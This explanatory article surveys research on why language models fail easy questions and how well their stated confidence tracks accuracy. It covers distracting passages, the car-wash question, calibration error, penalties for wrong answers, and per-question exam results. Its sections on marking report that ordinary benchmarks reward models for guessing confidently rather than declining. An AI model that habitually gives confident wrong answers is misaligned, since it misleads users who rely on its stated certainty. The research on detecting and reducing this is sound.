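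The passage did the most harm where the models had rated the problem easy. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem has no right answers to lose, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. If those cases stayed unsolved, the loss among the rest was about 20.5 points in the easiest quarter and 10.6 in the hardest. This remaining difference is less certain. Over the whole sample, the harm fell by 1.8 points for each extra point of rated difficulty. That figure dropped to about 1.4 when Akimitsu left out the cases that a model never solved, and to 0.9 among those it solved at least half the time. Neither of these smaller figures was significant at the usual 5% level.

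Akimitsu's title is based partly on another result, that the models rated problems as slightly easier when the passage was present. The difference was 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.071). A difficulty rating also doesn't measure confidence in an answer, since a model can rate a problem as hard and still have high confidence in its solution.

Marking errors probably do not explain the main result, although another language model, Grok 4.3, did most of the marking. A second model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample, and the loss was larger, at 21 points, on answers that a fixed rule could mark. The choice of problems is a greater limitation. They are hard for people, and no people attempted them, so the experiment cannot show whether economics students would ignore the passage. It also did not include a harmless passage of the same length for comparison,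 so it is unclear how much of the loss came from misleading content and how much from extra text. Akimitsu, the sole author, releases the problems only on request to keep them out of training data, so most readers cannot check that every passage is irrelevant.

### Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

A detail can mislead a model on a question that needs no training to answer. In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper AI put the question to each model ten times for its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Eleven models had passed on a single attempt, but only five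 were right all ten times. GPT-5 was right seven times.

Wu and colleagues drew on the question for the title and starting point of their collection of requests with hidden impossibilities. They use "salience bias" to mean a model's tendency to focus on the prominent details of a request, such as distances and prices, and overlook an unstated condition the task depends on.

Each item consists of a request, a statement of what makes it impossible, an explanation for the marker, and about six distracting numbers. In one, a user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres in an open funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per load, and asks for the number of trips and the cost, but the sand would run out of the funnel.

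Experts wrote the first examples and language models generated more. Automatic checks confirmed that each request was still impossible, that it read naturally, and that a model could not succeed by answering only a harmless part of it. One of four strong models then tried the request. If it spotted the problem at once, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better, and only requests that produced a failure entered the final set. All four were also among the 12 models that Wu and colleagues later tested, so this selection put them at a particular disadvantage. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still came first and second.

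To earn a "strict pass", a model must point out the impossibility near the start and decline to do the calculation. A model fails if it works out the number of trips and then adds that a funnel cannot hold sand. It also fails if it gives the warning first and then does the sums anyway, which Claude Opus 4.7 did in 13.5% of cases and GLM-5.1 in 44.0%. Eight of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the 1,145 items, and all 12 failed the same 207. A user who receives the sums with a clear warning is much better off than one who receives only the sums, so the pass rates understate how useful the models are.

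Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not apply it. For cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, the researchers removed the story and asked directly whether the underlying statement was true. The models answered satisfactorily more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence about the more worrying failures, because the test covered only questions where the model had already shown that it saw the problem.

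Adding a short instruction to first check the physical preconditions raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in the collection is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Researchers need matching requests that are possible to find out whether the instruction improves judgement or only makes models object more often.

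Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes a hidden condition and reverses the sensible choice. For example, someone who wants to wash a car must drive to the car wash, but someone who only wants to buy a gift card there can walk. Another pair changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer.

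For each model, Li and colleagues measured how often it chose the action that the hidden condition requires, first with the condition in place and then without it. They call the difference selectivity. A model that always answers "drive" scores 100% on the first measure and has a selectivity of zero.

| | Condition in place | Condition removed | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
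| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

All ten models in the study made more errors by applying a condition that was absent than by missing one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition but ranked only fourth in selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the study used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep.

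The original failure persisted in the group of scenarios where an object has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly 73% of the time in this group, compared with 92% or more in the others. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the ten models, but it came tenth of 12 in the study by Wu and colleagues, with a pass rate of 14.4%. GPT-5.4 ranked ninth for selectivity but fourth in Wu and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues offered two labelled options, while Wu and colleagues asked for a free response, put many numbers in the request and kept the items that models failed. A model can evidently choose well between two short options and still start a long calculation when answering freely, so neither result alone shows how well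 a model handles unstated conditions.

Instructions also look less helpful under paired scoring. When Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, selectivity changed by between −1.3 and +0.9 points. When told to list the necessary conditions, GPT-5.4 got no better at noticing real ones and applied absent ones 4.9 points more often. The gains that Wu and colleagues reported may therefore come partly from models applying conditions more often, whether or not they are present, though that study used different instructions, which nobody has tested on pairs. Even an instruction that works well alone may fail in a commercial product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 attempts when given a structured set of reasoning steps. When the same steps were placed inside two longer prompts of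 the kind companies use, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 0 of 20 with the other.

### Why models miss easy questions

Researchers have offered several explanations for these failures, and each predicts something different about which edits should help.

One explanation is that the model follows a familiar pattern instead of the detail that matters. People usually walk short distances, so the model says to walk. If this is right, the wrong answer should be the correct answer to the more common question, and weakening the familiar cue should reduce the errors. The bus problem in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up a whole number fits this explanation, since rounding up is correct in most problems of that type.

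Li and colleagues tested the idea directly on seven open models, whose internal probabilities they could read. They moved the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away in 14 steps and calculated a score at each distance:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. The researchers also computed this score for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In all seven models, the car-wash curve of score against distance had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the need to bring the car as decisive would have a flat car-wash curve, with a negative score at every distance.

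If a model's preference for walking to a nearby coffee shop is +8 and the mention of washing a car shifts the score by −5, the result is +3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of walking. At several kilometres, the preference for walking is much weaker, so the same shift is enough to produce the right answer. Six of the seven models said to walk at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, but only because it had little preference for walking. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was +0.9, and a shift of about −2.5 outweighed it. In a broader set of questions put to 14 models, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the researchers weakened the misleading cue. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, although the distance experiment covers only three scenarios.

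That account cannot explain a miscounted coffee mug, where the more likely cause is that the model never had the right information. A model receives text as tokens, so a whole word may reach it as one or two units without its separate letters, and it receives pictures in a form that may lose small details. Researchers can test this explanation by supplying the same content in another form, such as an accurate description of the picture or a word with spaces between its letters. If the errors disappear, the model could do the reasoning but could not read the original question. The large share of picture errors on Humanity's First Exam supports this explanation, as does the limited benefit of longer reasoning there. Długosz and colleagues cite similar findings for numbers, which models process differently depending on how the software splits the digits. But poor access to the input cannot explain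 the car-wash error, because the model receives every word it needs.

Models might also reason too little on questions that look simple. If so, they should do better when they reason for longer, and their errors should tend to come with short responses. Akimitsu's finding that the passage did the most harm on problems rated easy fits this explanation, but most of the other evidence does not. The models that reason by default lost nearly as many points to the passage as the others, and they reasoned no less when it was present. Extended thinking helped little on Tang's brainteasers, and Park and colleagues found exam questions that models got wrong only after reasoning at length. What a model checks may matter more than how long it reasons. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 passed 57.4% of items when given a loose instruction to check the preconditions, but 43.8% when made to follow fixed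 steps that included a verdict on whether the task was feasible.

The remaining explanation is that some easy questions are rare in training data. Bhatia's small model of the 15 puzzle shows how this can happen. It could solve scrambled boards but not a board one move from completion. The puzzle has 10,461,394,944,000 possible arrangements. Bhatia drew a million of them at random, had a conventional program solve each one, and trained the model to continue the record of moves. On 3,000 new boards, the model played exactly the program's moves 2,996 times, found a different solution twice and failed twice, so it had not simply memorised the solutions it was trained on.

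Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a sample of a million random boards would probably contain none that easy. The model was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels common in training, but its accuracy collapsed on easier boards. When given a board that was already solved, it made several moves instead of ending the game at once.

Yet all million training solutions end with the move that completes the puzzle. The model had learned to make that move after a long series of others, but it had almost certainly never seen a nearly finished board as a starting position, which is how Bhatia presented the easy task. A person who can solve a puzzle in 80 moves can also finish it when someone else has made the first 79, but nothing in its training taught the model to treat the two situations alike.

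Commercial models learn from a far wider range of material, so the puzzle illustrates a possible cause but does not measure how often it operates. For rarity to explain a chatbot's error, the question must be uncommon in its training data, and adding similar examples should fix the error. The first condition is plausible for something like the car-wash question, because people seldom write down questions whose answers are obvious to everyone. The training experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a shortage of easy examples does not always harm performance, though hard mathematics problems contain easy steps.

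The car-wash question has been widely discussed online since February 2026, so developers may have trained newer models on those discussions. Li and colleagues warn that this could inflate scores on similar questions. A model that has only learned the published answer should get the car wash right but fail a question with the same logic, such as the one about new tyres. If the model has instead learned to check where the car needs to be, it should answer both correctly and still recommend walking when the user only wants a gift card.

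## Measurements of the model's own confidence

Someone who asks a chatbot one question can't run paired experiments on it, but the chatbot's answer could include a confidence level. If wrong answers came with low confidence, the user would know which answers to check, even where the overall score doesn't indicate a problem.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. The model produces that percentage the way it produces any other text, so the figure can reflect habits of speech as well as the chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On one test, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, as people's estimates tend to be, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. In *Do Language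 Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), three models from 2024 were told to answer as an expert or as a layperson. They stated higher confidence as experts, although their accuracy was about the same in both roles.

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigned to its answer, such as the letter C in a multiple-choice test. Many companies don't release these probabilities, and they reveal little about confidence once the model has written out its reasoning. As Michael and colleagues point out, if the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model will almost certainly write C next, however poor it was. Further training can also distort the probabilities. A chart reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched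 its accuracy closely before OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards.

The remaining common method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. It misses consistent errors, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a confidence of 100%. When the answers differ, the correct one may not be among them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 every time.

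### Calibration error and what it averages away

The usual summary of these figures is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

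Here *n* is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in group *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into two groups. In the first group of 60, its average confidence is 95% and 90% of the answers are right. In the second group of 40, its average confidence is 70% and 60% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

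Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a weak category just as an overall score does. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with a confidence of 90%:

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 20 | 12 | 60% | +30 points |
| Everything else | 80 | 78 | 97.5% | −7.5 points |
| All answers | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a user who relies on the stated 90% confidence in the weak category will be wrong four times as often as expected. Calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each category before averaging would give an error of 12 points.

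Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help anyone find its errors. This model gave the same figure for all ten wrong answers as for the 90 right ones. To help find errors, its confidence would have to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and calibration error does not directly measure that difference.

### Calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*

The makers of *Humanity's Last Exam* asked every model for a confidence from 0% to 100% along with its answer. They report a variant of calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give results for models available at the launch and for some later ones. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*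 lists figures that Scale AI published in February 2026, which are in the last three rows here:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

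The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give an upper limit on the model's average confidence, since with this measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error. GPT-5's average confidence was at most 75%, probably well below GPT-4o's, so GPT-5 seems to be more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro may not be more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its calibration error is 22 points lower, but its accuracy is 24 points higher, so the improvement could come entirely from more right answers.

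These figures exaggerate how overconfident models are in general, especially for the models available when the exam launched. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if a test designer keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, it will appear overconfident by 90 percentage points. The exam's makers did roughly this when they rejected questions that leading models could answer.

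Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong. Those two subjects make up 18% of the exam, so even if the estimate held for all their questions, only about one exam question in twenty would have a wrong answer in the key for this reason, which is too few to explain calibration errors of around 50 points.

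### Overconfidence on hard questions

People overestimate their accuracy on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in 1977. One explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose someone's confidence moves half as far as their accuracy, and the two are equal at 70%. They will state 50% confidence on questions they get right 30% of the time, which is 20 points too high, and 83% on questions they get right 96% of the time, which is 13 points too low.

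Michael and colleagues looked for this effect in language models. They created a test called LifeEval so that they could change the difficulty of the questions without changing anything else. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at which the person will die and outputs the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables.

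For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was only 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. So the models followed the human pattern, with overconfidence for the narrow range and underconfidence for the wide one. Other tests gave similar results. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, but almost all were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

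The averages hide a large difference between chat models and reasoning models. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence on LifeEval rose for each one-point rise in difficulty. A model that made good guesses but never adjusted its confidence would score about 1. The chat models averaged 0.73, and one of them, Claude Haiku 3, scored 0.996, so it hardly adjusted its confidence at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. Their stated confidence also tracked the real probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

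This suggests that newer models have a weaker hard-easy effect, but LifeEval makes it unusually easy for a model to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the question, because the question gives the width of the range, and a one-year range is obviously harder than a 20-year one. A picture of coffee mugs gives no such clue that the model has miscounted. The researchers also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them, even though the model had warned the user in these cases.

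School subjects give a less artificial comparison. Xu and colleagues put high-school, college and expert questions to GPT-4o and asked for its confidence in each answer. Each cell shows its accuracy, followed by its ECE in points:

| | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 72.0% / 20.6 | 67.0% / 25.3 | 43.3% / 43.4 |
| Chemistry | 79.0% / 12.5 | 59.0% / 31.1 | 35.0% / 48.5 |
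| Biology | 94.8% / 2.9 | 95.7% / 4.0 | 68.6% / 20.1 |

Calibration was worst where accuracy was lowest. School level predicted neither well, since GPT-4o was more accurate and better calibrated on college biology than on high-school physics.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) converted 12 models' ratings of the effort a task would take into predictions of success, then compared these predictions with actual accuracy. For all 12 models, the predictions were more optimistic relative to accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model's predictions were 1.5 points too high on standard tasks and 25.7 points too high on hard ones.

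If this pattern holds generally, confident errors are rarer on easy questions than on hard ones, but harder to anticipate. In the table, GPT-4o got about 65% of expert chemistry questions wrong, with an average confidence of at most 84%. It got about 5% of high-school biology questions wrong, with an average confidence between 92% and 98%. A user who checked the lower-confidence answers would check much of the chemistry and skip most of the biology, including many of its errors.

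Even when a model is underconfident on easy questions, its stated confidence may not help users spot wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and states 95% confidence every time. Its confidence is four points too low, but it is the same for the ten wrong answers as for the right ones. To find out whether confidence can warn users about such errors, a researcher would have to compare the confidence of right and wrong answers within the easy questions. These studies report averages for whole groups of questions, which do not allow that comparison. Akimitsu's economics experiment is discouraging, since an irrelevant passage reduced the models' accuracy most on the problems they had rated easy.

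Older evidence indicates that models are less likely to admit ignorance when a question looks manageable. *The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) gave models 675 unsolved problems as multiple-choice questions, with "I don't know" as the correct option. In one published example, a model rejected that option because it was "not an answer at all". GPT-4 chose it for 35.8% of the harder problems and 20.0% of the simpler ones. Another language model had sorted the problems by difficulty, and since all of them were unsolved, "simpler" only means that they looked more manageable.

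Asking models about their confidence in a different way can improve calibration. Xu and colleagues also showed models ten questions at once and asked how many they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. This reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on expert chemistry from 48.5 to 16.1 points, and its average ECE across the nine groups in the table from 23.2 to 13.2. But GPT-4o's ECE on high-school biology rose from 2.9 to 6.1, and Llama 3 70B's on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1. A prediction of eight correct answers out of ten also doesn't show which two are likely to be wrong.

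### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of marking tests encourages models to give confident wrong answers. When a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model that is only 10% sure of an answer still gains 0.1 points on average by giving it, so the best strategy is always to guess. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so they end up favouring models that guess.

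*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, revises the group's argument and compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Despite the test's name, its questions are not easy for people. One asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
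| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead did not come from greater knowledge.

Most tests still reward models for guessing, as o4-mini does, instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its marking guide suggests that a reply such as "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. Scale AI publishes calibration errors for *Humanity's Last Exam* and stresses their importance, but ranks the models by accuracy.

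The argument may help explain why, in the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues, newer models gave wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question. It explains errors on easy questions less well, because it accounts for a model that guesses when it is unsure but not for one that is nearly certain of a wrong answer. Separately, Kalai and colleagues show that a model will tend to make up answers about arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. They note that models seldom get frequently repeated facts wrong. They attribute miscounted letters mainly to models reading text as tokens rather than individual letters, and suggest that rarity in training data may explain errors on trick questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

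### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, the tester solves L/(1 + L) = *t*, which gives

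L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point when *t* = 0.5, 3 points when *t* = 0.75, and 9 points when *t* = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. A tester can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving *t* points for "I don't know".

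Many human exams have penalized wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold and want established benchmarks to adopt the scheme. If a test doesn't state its penalty, developers can reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be. If it does, the tester can also check whether the model declines to answer more often when the penalty is larger.

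The *Nature* version tests the idea with a simple way of reducing errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, and then the same model judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it declines. The percentages of wrong answers here follow from the published scores:

| | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
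|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the check raised all four models' scores. The wrong answers that remained, on 9% to 20% of the questions, were ones where the model had judged its two answers consistent.

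The researchers also report that the check improved scores when there was no penalty, but that comparison is weaker because they changed the method. They instructed the models never to decline, so each model chose the better of its two answers instead.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, which is direct evidence that they overestimated their chance of being right on these questions.

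### Can models tell when to decline?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues that better marking can't solve the problem because a language model can't detect when it lacks the facts. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts.

The SimpleQA results contradict the strong form of this claim. GPT-5-mini was right on about 22% of its attempts when it had to guess, and on 43% when it was free to decline. If it had declined at random, the share would have stayed near 22%, so it must have had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong. That information was limited, since more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. The objection is also stronger for mistakes such as a miscounted mug, where the model may have no sign that it is wrong. If a model is 97% sure of a wrong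 answer, even a 9-point penalty for a wrong answer gives it no reason to decline.

Another reply, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), accepts the argument about incentives but holds that new marking rules can have only a limited effect. The rules affect which models developers release, but they change training only where developers also train on the benchmark. Some researchers train models on GSM8K's school word problems, rewarding the right number and nothing else. A model trained this way learns to produce a number whether or not it has good grounds, and the paper argues that this habit carries over to tasks where the model should decline to answer.

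Developers can train models with a reward for saying "I don't know", as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward acts as the threshold *t* in the formula above, so a high reward trains a model to decline questions it would probably have answered correctly.

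*I-CALM* (2026) notes that much of the research on declining to answer uses questions that have no valid answer or leave out necessary information. Good results on those questions may not carry over to easy ones, which most people can answer, because the model then has to detect a doubtful answer of its own rather than a fault in the question.

### Current results with penalties

Some testers already subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scores range from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Declining to answer loses no points, and the penalty for a wrong answer is equivalent to 1 point, or a confidence threshold of 50%.

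When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Anthropic led the index because its models gave fewer wrong answers. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43.

Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining nearly three times out of four. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would score about −5, although a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often.

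MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of false answers on the test, at 1%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate is only informative together with the number of right answers.

The questions on AA-Omniscience are difficult, so these results show little about how often models make confident mistakes on easy ones. But the same marking would make such mistakes more visible. Suppose one model answers 990 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and gets ten wrong, while another answers 980 correctly and declines the other 20. Under ordinary marking, the first model scores 99% and the second 98%. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the first model's score falls to 90%, while the second's stays at 98%.

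## Item and category results from professional and academic exams

Scoring that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily still produces a single number, so a user who wants to know which questions a model fails needs the results for each item. Five studies from 2026 report at least some of these results. Four tested models on questions about physics, medical genetics, Colombian law and spatial reasoning, and the fifth gave models clerical work on a medical exam. Only the physics study also reports how people did on each question, so only it can show directly whether models fail where people succeed.

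### A physics question that most students get right

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models a test of 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion. The test had never been online, so the models had almost certainly not seen its questions in training. The researchers sent each question to each model 30 times as a screenshot between December 2025 and January 2026, which gave 1,890 answers. They compared these with the answers of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento.

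Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6%, GPT-5.2 73.3% and the students 61.5%. Judging by the averages, a student would do well to consult any of the three models. These are the percentages of correct answers on six of the questions:

| Question | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
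| 4: Speed of a drone seen from a boat | 84 | 93 | 40 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 21: Orbital motion | 81 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 97 | 93 |
| 20: A complex diagram | 53 | 93 | 13 | 10 | 63 | 50 |
| 16: Liquid on a slope with friction | 39 | 57 | 33 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| 17: Pendulum in free fall | 31 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 15: Liquid on a slope without friction | 21 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 60 | 90 |

In question 4, Alice is on a boat moving steadily along a river while a drone flies straight across it. The student has to say whether the drone's speed is greater, smaller or the same from Alice's point of view, or whether that is impossible to tell without numbers. From the boat, the drone moves across the river and also backwards at the boat's speed. These two movements are at right angles, so

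speed seen from the boat = √(drone's speed² + boat's speed²)

This is always greater than the drone's own speed. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 answered "impossible to determine" all 30 times because it misread the drone's path. In each written explanation, it described the drone as flying partly along the river, then applied the physics correctly to that path. If the drone had flown at a slant, the answer would have depended on the numbers.

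The main comparison is unfair to GPT-5.2, which ran with reasoning off while the Gemini models used their full reasoning. The researchers wanted the same temperature for every model, and OpenAI doesn't let users set a temperature while reasoning is on. When they repeated the test with reasoning on, GPT-5.2's average rose to about 85%. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on the pendulum question and from 7% to 90% on the frictionless slope question, where it had chosen the same wrong option 93% of the time. But on the drone question, it got 2 of 30 answers right with medium reasoning and 4 of 30 with high reasoning. As on Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning helped little when the model had misread the picture.

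Tufino and colleagues also suggest that too much reasoning can do harm, because correct answers fell from 7 to 4 out of 30 on question 16 and from 19 to 15 on question 20 between the medium and high reasoning settings. Chance could easily produce drops of this size.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 scored below 10% on three questions, but only the drone question was easy for the students. Only 39% of them solved the question about a slope with friction and 21% the one without, so GPT-5.2's failures on those two are hardly absurd. "Easy" here means easy for physics students, because the general public did not take the test.

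Students' results did not predict which questions GPT-5.2 would get wrong with high reasoning. It averaged 86.0% on the ten questions that at least three quarters of students answered correctly and 85.8% on the other eleven. Much of this similarity comes from the drone question. Without it, GPT-5.2 would have averaged 94% on the easier group.

A single word can also make an easy question hard for a model. The first question was translated from Italian, and the English version used the word "comoving". GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer 97% of the time, apparently because the word has a special meaning in Einstein's theory of relativity. When the researchers replaced it with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time, while 87% of the students answered correctly. The researchers' averages include only the reworded result.

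Even a full table of right and wrong answers can hide errors. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing of the frictionless slope in 23 of its 30 answers but chose the correct option every time, because its mistake concerned only one of the wrong options. A student who asked it to explain the drawing would often have received a false description with the correct answer.

A new version of a model can also get different questions wrong, so what users learned about the old version's weak spots may no longer apply. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and the researchers ran its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a different temperature and reasoning setting. The average rose by less than five points, but accuracy rose from 13% to 100% on question 20 and fell from 40% to 17% on the drone question.

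### Errors on exams that no people took

A breakdown of a model's scores can show that its performance is uneven, but without human results it can't show that the model fails on questions people find easy. The errors reported in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) illustrate this problem. The researchers gave five models 100 four-option questions through the models' ordinary chat apps, once in English and once in Turkish. They took half the questions from a published book for specialists preparing for board exams and wrote the other half themselves.

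The models got 977 of 1,000 answers right. Scores ranged from 95.0% for Grok 4 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, but there were too few errors to rank the models reliably. The models answered 88 of the questions correctly every time. All 23 errors were on the other 12 questions, and ten of those errors were on two questions.

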